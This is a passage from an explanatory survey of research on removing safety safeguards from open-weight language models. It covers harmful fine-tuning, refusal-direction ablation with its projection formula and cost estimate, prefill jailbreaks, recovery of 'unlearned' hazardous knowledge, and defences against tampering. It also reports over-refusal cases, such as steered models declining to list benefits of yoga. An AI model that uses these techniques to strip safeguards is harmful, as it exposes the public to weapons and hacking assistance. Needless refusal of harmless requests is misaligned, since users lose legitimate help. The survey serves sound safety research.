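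*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with ordinary refusal training, on 40 harmful requests. Another model scored the answers for harm from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.09 when Llama wrote the whole answer, and 0.59 when the researchers supplied an agreeable opening and Llama continued from it.

Making the model more willing to start answering may therefore be enough to undo its refusal training. Fine-tuning doesn't have to teach it anything about weapons or hacking, or reverse each refusal it learned. In another of the 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues wrote ten harmless examples that encouraged obedience. After training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied fully with up to 87.3% of harmful requests and Llama 2 with up to 72.1%. The examples contained no dangerous information, so any that the models then provided came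 from their earlier training. None of the automatic filters that Qi and colleagues tried flagged the examples.

### The gap in larger models

If refusal training leaves knowledge in place, it masks more in a more knowledgeable model. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and measured its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and its compliance with harmful requests before and after. The table gives their results for biology, with the last column showing the safety gap, which is the change in the product of accuracy and compliance.

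| Model | Accuracy before | Compliance before | Compliance after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 51% | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 0.41 |
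| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81% | 20% | 95% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 0.60 |

Fine-tuning changed accuracy by at most one percentage point, except in the smallest Qwen model, whose accuracy fell from 51% to 45%. The refusals had been hiding the knowledge without reducing it. Results were similar in the other two subjects. The largest Llama model's compliance rose from 6% to 86% in chemistry and from 5% to 87% in computer security.

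Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger, which is right as a general trend but not at every step. The gap dips at Llama 3.3 70B because that model already complied with 18% of the requests before anyone tampered with it. An earlier 70-billion-parameter version, Llama 3.1, complied with 39% and had a gap of only 0.34.

The smallest Qwen models have almost no gap because they complied with about three-quarters of harmful requests even with their safeguards in place. A small gap can mean that a model is harmless or that its safeguards barely work, so someone deciding whether to release a model should also look at its score without safeguards. In the Llama family, this score rises with each increase in model size, from 0.33 for the smallest model to 0.68 for the largest. In the Qwen family, it rises from 0.23 to 0.78 and then levels off.

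Knowledge explains only part of the increase. Between the smallest and largest Llama, accuracy grew by a factor of 1.5 and compliance after fine-tuning by a factor of 1.4, so the same 51 examples also worked better on the larger model. Knowledge matters more after the correction for guessing described earlier. Accuracy then grows by a factor of 1.9, and the gap grows from 0.24 to 0.62.

With safeguards in place, most of the Llama models score below 0.05 regardless of size. A developer who tested only the models with safeguards would see consistently low scores even as the hidden capability grew from one model to the next. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or the Chinese open-weight developer DeepSeek had tested their models with safeguards removed.

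### Whether the scores exaggerate the danger

Picking the right answer from four options is much easier than guiding someone through a dangerous project. A model may recognise a correct fact about a virus and still give useless advice when an experiment goes wrong. The compliance score doesn't show whether a model can give useful guidance either, because another language model judges the replies and no expert checks whether the instructions would work.

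Dombrowski and colleagues call their measure a proxy that may overestimate dangerous capability. They also acknowledge that two model families are too few to establish a general rule, and that neither had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their scores measure whether an answer is inappropriate, but not how much harm it could do.

The study also has direct evidence that multiple-choice tests can miss ways that fine-tuning makes a model a worse assistant. Dombrowski and colleagues asked the models 100 harmless trivia questions that required written answers, and had another model rate the replies. After harmful fine-tuning, the smallest Llama's rating fell from 80% to 58%, although its multiple-choice accuracy in biology had not changed. The largest Llama's rating fell only from 97% to 92%.

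This weakens any claim about how dangerous a particular model is. A score of 0.68 does not mean that a model would succeed at 68% of the steps in making a weapon. The finding that refusal training masks knowledge is weakened much less, because the same test, whatever its faults, gave almost the same result before and after. The trend with model size is weakened more than that finding but less than claims about a particular model. Practical usefulness could grow more slowly than test scores, or faster, since the larger models lost less of their ability to write good answers.

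### When refusals survive

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning can accidentally damage a model's refusals. This led to the stronger claim that almost any fine-tuning destroys them, but later results are mixed. Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on ordinary tasks, and the resulting models gave harmful answers to 19–31% of harmful requests. Dombrowski and colleagues saw a much larger effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Its compliance with harmful biology requests rose from 0% to 74% after fine-tuning on 50 harmless examples and to 86% after 1,000, even though many of the examples showed the model refusing harmful requests.

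*Alignment via Training Against Probes*, published in September 2026, reports the opposite for a closely related model. To test a different way of making a model safe, the researchers first deleted the refusal behaviour from a copy of Llama 3 8B. They then used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when the model was writing something harmful, and trained the model to avoid the activity the probe flagged. The most successful versions of this training kept updating the probe as the model changed.

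On the 40 harmful requests, the best of these models lowered the average harm score from 0.76 to 0.05. It rarely refused outright and often reinterpreted the request as something innocent. When asked how to make a bomb, one of the probe-trained models gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Deleting the refusal behaviour a second time had little effect on the models trained with continuously updated probes, presumably because they did not rely on refusal.

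The researchers then fine-tuned four probe-trained models and the ordinary Llama 3 8B on 400 conversations, repeating each run three times. When all the conversations were harmless, the four probe-trained models became unsafe. One model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 and another's from 0.08 to 0.91. The ordinary model's score barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.12.

Harmless fine-tuning therefore does not always destroy refusals, and a new safeguard that resists one kind of tampering can be more vulnerable to another kind than the safeguard it replaced. The researchers suggest that the probe training was a small update to a model that complied with harmful requests, and that further training overrode it. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the wrapper finding. If it is right, the comparison is also somewhat uneven, because Meta had put far more training into the original Llama's refusals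 than the researchers put into their replacement.

It is less clear why Llama 3 8B kept its refusals here and lost many of them in the experiments by Aliev and colleagues. The studies used different training data, test requests and scoring methods. Qi and colleagues also found that more intensive training weakened refusals more, and Dombrowski and colleagues searched automatically for training settings because small differences can decide whether a safeguard survives. The September 2026 result covers one model under one set of conditions, so it disproves the claim that any fine-tuning undoes refusal training but does not show that fine-tuning on harmless data is usually safe.

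A company that adapts a model to its own business would do well to test the refusals again afterwards and repair them if necessary. Aliev and colleagues propose attaching a small network that screens requests. In their tests, this reduced harmful answers to below 1% and barely changed performance on ordinary tasks. Like any filter, it helps an honest company but does not stop someone who has the weights and wants harmful answers.

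Such a person can also choose the training data. When 80 of the 400 training conversations were harmful, making up about 7% of the text, the ordinary Llama 3 8B's harm score rose to 0.86.

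## Removing refusal by editing a model's weights

A model fine-tuned on harmful examples may have learned some of the content of its dangerous answers from those examples. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed refusals without further training. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that largely determines whether it refuses, and deleted it by changing the weights with a formula. Like fine-tuning on harmless examples, this edit gives the model no new information about weapons or hacking.

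### The refusal direction

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token it processes. In a large model, the list has several thousand numbers. Each layer of the network reads the list and adds something to each number, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. Researchers picture the list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many think models represent concepts, such as the sentiment of a text or its language, as directions in this space.

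Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal by subtracting a model's average list for harmless requests from its average list for harmful ones. Suppose the lists have only two numbers, and the averages are (7, 9) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (6, 8), which has a length of 10. Dividing by the length gives a direction of length one, $r$ = (0.6, 0.8).

Deleting this direction from a list $x$ means measuring how far $x$ extends along $r$ and subtracting that amount:

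$$x' = x - r\,(r^{\mathsf T}x)$$

Here $r^{\mathsf T}x$ is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in $r$ and $x$. For $x$ = (2, 11) it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 11 = 10. Subtracting ten times $r$, which is (6, 8), leaves $x'$ = (−4, 3). $x'$ has no component along $r$, since 0.6 × (−4) + 0.8 × 3 = 0. Its component at right angles to $r$, along (−0.8, 0.6), is still 5.

The same operation, called projection, works on the weights. If $W$ is a grid of weights whose output goes into the list, the edited grid is

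$$W' = W - r\,r^{\mathsf T}W$$

The new grid's output has no component along $r$ and is otherwise unchanged. Arditi and colleagues prove that this change to the weights has exactly the same effect as deleting the direction from the model's activity each time it runs. Such a deletion is called ablation, and this one is popularly known as "abliteration".

### Deleting and adding the direction

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Deleting the direction made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers instead.

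The researchers then did the reverse, adding the direction to the models' activity while the models responded to 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse these too. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B declined because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Adding the direction was enough to cause refusals even when the models had a good answer. This rules out the explanation that the first experiment stopped refusals only because deleting any important-looking direction disrupts a model.

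For six of the models, Arditi and colleagues also measured how often a separate classifier labeled responses to 159 harmful requests as compliant.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit, with standing instructions | After the edit, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
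| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The standing instructions are text that a developer puts before every conversation, and Llama 2's tell it to avoid harmful content. The edited Llama models still mostly followed them, so deleting the direction had not removed every mechanism that produces refusals. This gives little protection in practice, because anyone who has the weights can leave the instructions out. The difference between the Llama and Qwen models is also hard to explain, since giving Llama's instructions to the Qwen models hardly changed their behaviour.

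Some jailbreaks may work by suppressing the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues studied a string of text that makes the smallest Qwen model comply when a user adds it to a harmful request. The string reduced activity along the refusal direction almost to the level of a harmless request, whereas random strings of the same length did not. The study covered only one such string in one model, so the result may not explain jailbreaks in general.

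Arditi and colleagues estimated that the edit costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with the $200 that Lermen and colleagues had spent on fine-tuning a year earlier.

### Whether the edit damages the model

Deleting a direction could remove useful abilities along with the refusals. Arditi and colleagues gave the largest model in each family three general tests before and after the edit: school science questions, mathematical word problems and MMLU. No score changed by more than 1.5 points, and seven of the fifteen rose. Scores on a fourth test, which checks whether models repeat popular falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Its questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so some change is unsurprising.

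After ablation, as after fine-tuning, multiple-choice scores can hide damage to a model's written answers. An appendix to *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tests written answers. Llama 3.3 70B and an ablated version wrote complete procedures for 20 harmless tasks based on articles in a chemistry journal. Another model compared their answers with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 8, where 4 means equally good. The original averaged 0.87 and the ablated version 0.81, a gap only slightly larger than the margins of error of 0.03 and 0.04. Fine-tuning the ablated version on harmless chemistry raised its score to 1.41, an increase ten times the size of that gap.

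However, both scores are near the bottom of the scale, where a model has little room to get worse. Kaunismaa and colleagues also used a ready-made ablated model that its makers had fine-tuned and compressed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the edit. The fine-tuning might have repaired some damage from the edit.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested ablation for a legitimate purpose, helping courts with texts about crimes. Ablating a Llama model lowered its translation quality by 0.01 to 0.09 points on a five-point scale. The original model sometimes omitted crucial details of an offence from its summaries, while the ablated model included them.

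*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) reports the clearest damage. After ablation, a Qwen 2.5 model lost 20 points on a test of everyday moral judgement and scored close to chance. It answered "no" almost every time it was asked whether a situation was wrong. It could still pick out harmful situations in multiple-choice questions, so the edit seems to have affected its answers more than its ability to recognise harm. Models based on Llama lost little general reasoning ability. A 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, which may explain why the Qwen model could still recognise harm.

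Moderate damage to a model's harmless abilities would not matter much to an attacker. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that ablation had mixed effects on these abilities, but noted that an attacker can keep both versions of the model and use the edited one only for harmful questions.

Together, these results are strong evidence that, in models trained to refuse in the usual way, the mechanism for refusing is separate from the knowledge used to answer. They do not prove that every safeguard is separable. If a model never learned a dangerous subject, the edit has nothing to uncover, and a developer might find a way to train refusals that can't be separated from the model's useful abilities. Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and warn that it may not hold for larger or future models. They are also unsure what the direction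 represents, which might be "harm" or "danger", with refusal as a consequence.

### One direction or several

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that more than one direction controls refusal. It identified cone-shaped regions with up to five dimensions in versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, and any direction inside such a cone controls refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied refusals beyond those of harmful requests, such as when a question lacks necessary information or asks for something the model cannot do. They calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical similarity was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were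 nearly at right angles.

Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. As the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the reply, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more details. Removing a direction was more selective. Without the direction for safety refusals, models almost never refused on safety grounds, but they still declined about 30–50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals of every kind.

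So a single direction is too simple a description of how models refuse, but it may be enough for someone who only wants to stop safety refusals. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) makes the same distinction and finds that refusals have not become uniformly harder to remove from newer open-weight models.

A single deletion may be so effective because of how developers train refusals. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, and *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found, in a model with 1 billion parameters, that training on those words pushes the model's activity along the refusal direction. When the training examples opened in more varied ways, the effect spread over more dimensions and ablation became less effective. According to the paper, varied openings are unlikely to be a complete defence.

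### Spreading refusal out

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the whole refusal, not just its first words. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful requests, each paired with a longer reply that introduced the topic neutrally, refused, and explained why helping would be wrong. They mixed in 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers. Then they calculated a new refusal direction for each model, ablated it, and asked the models 550 harmful questions.

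| Model | Refusals before ablation | Refusals after ablation | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 20.7% | 47.5% | 46.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, longer refusals | 100% | 92.7% | 46.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, longer refusals | 100% | 90.9% | 65.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, longer refusals | 100% | 96.7% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

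In two of the three defended models, ablation lowered MMLU scores by about five points, compared with about one point in the undefended versions. Refusal had apparently become entangled with other abilities, so an attacker who deleted part of it also damaged those abilities. This is direct evidence that refusal is not always separable. However, it comes from small models and one form of attack, and the third model kept its refusals after ablation with almost no loss of ability.

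Developers can also try to build in safety during pretraining. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) compared six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had added safety measures one at a time. The study tested each version, along with four ordinary open-weight models, on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after ablation.

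One version had learned from safe text and from unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones. Before ablation it refused the most harmful requests, but ablation removed many of its refusals. Adding tags that marked harmful text during training made the refusals much more durable. The version that combined safe text, rewriting, tags and examples of refusals changed least. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach. This is plausible, but none of their six versions used refusals alone, so the evidence has to come from the ordinary models, and their results were mixed. Among those from other developers, Llama 3.3 lost the most refusals, while Alibaba's Qwen3 lost none.

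*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive comparison of defences so far, suggests that the edit was too weak for Qwen3. It tested seven defences on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, against four ways of editing refusal out of the weights and a jailbreak that starts the model's reply with an agreeable opening. Without a defence, Qwen3 14B had the second-worst overall result of the eight models.

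Their own defence, INSEP, targets the calculation that the attacker relies on. It measures how well a model's activity separates harmful from harmless requests along the refusal direction:

$$d = \frac{(m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}})^2}{v_{\text{harmful}} + v_{\text{harmless}}}$$

The $m$ values are the average positions along the direction, and the $v$ values are the variances, which measure how widely requests scatter around those averages. In the earlier example the averages are 10 apart along $r$. If both variances are 4, then $d$ = 100/8 = 12.5, and the two kinds of request hardly overlap. INSEP trains the model to reduce $d$ while still refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If training left the averages only 1 apart, with the same variances, $d$ would fall to 0.125. An attacker would then learn very little from the difference between the averages, and the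 model would have to base its refusals on something that deleting this direction does not remove.

After ordinary ablation of Qwen 2.5 7B, a classifier rated the harmfulness of the model's answers at 0.80 out of 1 without a defence and 0.05 with INSEP. After an automated attack that searches for the most effective version of the edit, the scores were 0.85 without a defence and 0.17 with INSEP. INSEP also had the best average result across the eight models on a combined score for harm, answer quality and general knowledge.

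The combined score matters because a model can score low on harm while giving incoherent answers or refusing harmless requests. One rival defence reduced harm after ablation to 0.04 on the same Qwen model, but only 54% of the model's answers were coherent. Another almost eliminated harm in a small Llama model, which then refused 86% of harmless requests. On the combined score, each of the six rival defences did worse than no defence on at least one model.

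Brugere and colleagues say that INSEP makes attacks harder but not impossible. Their attackers mostly calculated the refusal direction from requests like those used to train the defence, and did not search for new directions suited to the defended model. The researchers also did not test fine-tuning on harmful examples, which they treat as a separate threat. INSEP is designed to keep a model's general knowledge intact, so it makes refusal harder to remove but leaves dangerous capabilities in place.

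### Compliance with the refusal direction intact

A modified model can comply with harmful requests even though its refusal direction is still there. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, examined 14 models to test whether tampering could be detected from their internal activity. Messenger measured the distance between a model's average activity on harmful and on harmless requests, in standard deviations, which would be 5 in the invented example above. Messenger also measured how far the direction between those averages had turned from the original model's, gave each model 20 harmful requests, and sorted the modified and untrained models into four classes.

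| Class | Separation in standard deviations | Refusal direction | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training removed or never given (4 models) | 0.5–1.4 | Absent or different | 75–95% |
| Refusal direction deleted from the weights (Llama 3.1 8B) | 3.3, down from 5.7 | Turned a long way | 93% |
| Different form of deletion (Gemma 2 9B) | 4.5, down from 4.7 | Turned slightly | 100% |
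| Fine-tuned to comply (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.5, down from 5.7 | Intact | 97% |

The fine-tuned model in the last row distinguishes harmful from harmless requests about as well as the original does, along much the same direction, but it answers nearly all of them. Neither of Messenger's measurements can detect this kind of change. The model's developers have not published how they trained it, so Messenger can only suggest explanations, such as changes confined to the network's last stages, where the model turns its activity into words.

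Three of the four classes are based on one model each, so they are better read as examples than as an established classification. The measurements are also imprecise. A test based on the separation alone classified 10 of the 14 models correctly, and many models' scores could fall on either side of the threshold depending on which requests Messenger used. The official chat version of Mistral 7B could be mistaken for a tampered model, because it had a separation of only 1.4 and answered 95% of the harmful requests.

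The fine-tuned Llama is only one example, but it shows that a model can stop refusing without losing its refusal direction. This matters for defences such as INSEP, because protecting that direction from deletion would not have kept the model refusing.

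## Unlearning hazardous knowledge and recovering it

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge, so that someone who gets past the refusals still can't obtain it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method that seemed to delete it. Within a year, other researchers had recovered most of the apparently deleted knowledge.

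### What the questions test

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the set of multiple-choice questions used for the safety-gap scores above. It cost over $200,000 to develop. The first release had 4,157 questions, of which 1,520 covered biology, 2,225 computer security and 412 chemistry. A later version has 3,668 questions.

The questions cover topics such as earlier steps towards a weapon, neighbouring subjects and single components. At least two experts checked each question. They judged 122 of the biology questions too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues kept these as a private test. Models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the private ones.

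Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, while a model with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together. The first claim is true only if the score reflects everything the model knows.

### Scrambling a model's activity

Their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), needs a collection of hazardous text and a collection of harmless text. The hazardous text for biology was the scientific papers the question writers had drawn on, and for computer security it was passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The harmless text came from Wikipedia. They did not train the model on the test questions. Li and colleagues did not apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

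RMU works on the list of numbers that the model keeps for each token, at one chosen layer. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\,\lVert M(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\,\lVert M(t) - M_0(t) \rVert^2$$

Here $M(t)$ is the list for token $t$ in the model being trained, and $M_0(t)$ is the same token's list in the original model. The vector $u$ is a fixed random direction of length one, $c$ is a large number, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term pulls the activity on hazardous text towards one arbitrary point, while the second keeps the activity on harmless text where it was.

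Suppose again that the lists have only two numbers, with $u$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ = 50, so that the arbitrary point is (30, 40). In the original model, words about two different viruses might produce (2, 11) and (7, 3). After training, both produce something close to (30, 40), so the later layers can no longer distinguish them and receive much larger numbers than before. A word about gardening still produces the same numbers as it did before training.

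Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight chat models. Random guessing would score 25% on the first three tests in the table, and MT-Bench conversation scores are out of 10.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
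| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr. They lowered its biology score only to between 44% and 60%, and its MMLU score fell by 7 to 17 points.

Overall MMLU accuracy changed little, but it fell more in some subjects. With the first version of the method, Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU's introductory virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, while its accuracy on college biology barely changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method unlearns too much.

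They also looked for knowledge that the scores might not reflect. Simple classifiers trained to read the answers from the model's internal activity did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks, run on just two questions, succeeded against the original Yi 34B in under 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. When they trained an unlearned model further on text about computer security, its score on that subject recovered. They considered this outside the method's purpose, since a company that keeps its model on its own servers can always apply unlearning last. They left relearning in open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

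The knowledge might survive because the formula rewards the model for scrambling its activity on hazardous topics, and no term measures whether the facts are still in the weights. A classifier that reads the scrambled activity can't detect this either.

### Recovery with unrelated text

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues released. They compared it with two models they trained from the original Zephyr, one with NPO, another unlearning method, and one with refusal training on the same hazardous subjects. The original Zephyr scored 64.4% on WMDP biology in their tests.

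| Safeguard | With the safeguard | After training on ten unrelated examples | After deleting directions from its activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% |

The ten examples contained none of the knowledge in the test, so they could not have taught it to the model. They restored 92% of the accuracy that RMU had taken away, compared with 80% for refusal training and 66% for NPO. By this measure, RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training, even though it was designed to delete knowledge. With 1,000 unrelated examples, all three models recovered completely.

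Łucki and colleagues also raised the RMU model's score to 53.9% with a jailbreak, without changing any weights. They used a modified version of the automated search that had failed for Li and colleagues, so the earlier failure reflected the limits of that search and was weak evidence about what knowledge the model retained.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reaches a similar conclusion by looking inside the model. It attributes RMU's effect mainly to "junk" that floods the model's internal activity on hazardous topics. Removing the junk made the model coherent again and recovered much, but not all, of its knowledge. The paper attributes the remaining loss to a second, deeper mechanism. Łucki and colleagues put the recovery at 54.2% when they deleted a single direction and 64.7% when they deleted a different direction at each layer. Some of the loss attributed to the deeper mechanism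 may therefore have been more junk that a single direction does not capture.

### Telling hidden facts from deleted ones

If a model regains knowledge after retraining on the deleted material itself, the retraining may have uncovered the knowledge or taught it again. The cost-of-recovery test can distinguish these cases, but it needs a comparison model that never had the knowledge, which is rarely available. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to distinguish them without one.

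They start with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has really lost this fact, its weights should be no different, apart from chance variation in training, from what they would have been if the true year were 1949. In symbols,

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the right answer, $\theta$ is the original weights, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is the amount of information that one carries about the other.

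Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly. They make the model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of various twentieth-century events, then retrain it on four-fifths of those facts and test it on the rest. The dates used in retraining do not reveal the others, so if the model can now date the remaining events, those dates must still have been in its weights after unlearning. Retraining on the first group can make the second accessible again because the same unlearning hid both.

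They tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts included historical dates, general knowledge from MMLU, and WMDP questions with overlaps removed. They retrained both the unlearned model and the original on some of the facts, then tested both on the rest. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on those left-out facts divided by the original's. For facts learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% for every method, among models that had lost no more than 5% of their general accuracy.

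The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge the attack recovers, because it doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%. With the correction described earlier, the share recovered falls to about 81%, which is still most of the knowledge.

Applying RMU more strongly damaged the model without removing most of the facts. Retraining still recovered most of the historical dates after RMU had cut the model's general accuracy to 25%.

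Two checks support the design. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays and applied the retraining to a model that had never seen them. It scored at most 31.2% on the birthdays left out of retraining, so retraining taught it very little about them. In the second, they deliberately hid the birthdays in a model by teaching them to the first half of the network and then suppressing them using only the second half. Suppression cut the model's accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

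Unlearning appeared to succeed in only one experiment, which also used the birthdays. When the researchers taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied the three methods normally, two of the methods had recovery rates below 35%, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored near the surface and are easier to erase, like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. Many studies test unlearning on invented facts added this way, which may make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

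Failure to recover the facts would not prove that they were gone, because a method could hide each fact separately, so that retraining on some would not restore the others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as writing code, which nobody can divide into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

### Training against the attack in advance

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prepare a model for retraining before its release. Their method, TAR, starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. In each round it simulates fine-tuning attacks on the model, measures how well the safeguard survives, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attacks would achieve less:

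$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attacks}}\big[L_{\text{hazard}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{general}}(\theta)$$

The first term is low when an attacked model remains unhelpful on hazardous subjects. The second term preserves the model's general abilities, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance between the terms.

The method's success depends heavily on how $L_{\text{hazard}}$ measures unhelpfulness. An objective from earlier work rewarded the model for maximizing the attacker's prediction errors, but the model learned to produce enormous errors in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being as uncertain as possible after an attack, and this objective remained effective throughout the simulated attacks.

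They tested the result against up to 26 attacks, many of a type not used in training, and reported that it resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, while 12 other safeguards resisted far fewer. They did not try to stop an attacker who could spend a large fraction of the original pretraining cost, since that attacker could train a model without safeguards anyway.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and a similar defence called RepNoise, and they warn against relying too much on such methods in their current state. Small differences in the attack's training settings can be enough to remove a safeguard that supposedly resists tampering, as Dombrowski and colleagues summarise the finding. Deeb and Roger similarly found that, after a wide search over training settings, fine-tuning a model protected with RepNoise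 gave accuracy as high as fine-tuning the unprotected model.

The attacker has an advantage even when the developer has tested the defence against 26 attacks. The developer has to finalise the defence before release, whereas the attacker can keep trying settings afterwards and needs only one that works.

In later work, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* raised attack success rates against defences of this kind from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, using methods that needed little compute and no further training. *TamperTest* proposes measuring a model throughout an attack instead of only before and after, which would show whether a safeguard fails at once or weakens gradually.

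### Training a fresh model on the unlearned one

All of these methods adjust weights that already contain the knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) argues that starting from such weights is the problem.

Researchers trained a small model, with 100 million parameters, on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean, but when both models were trained on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model did. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. An arithmetic experiment, in which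 the skills to forget were multiplication and division, gave the same result.

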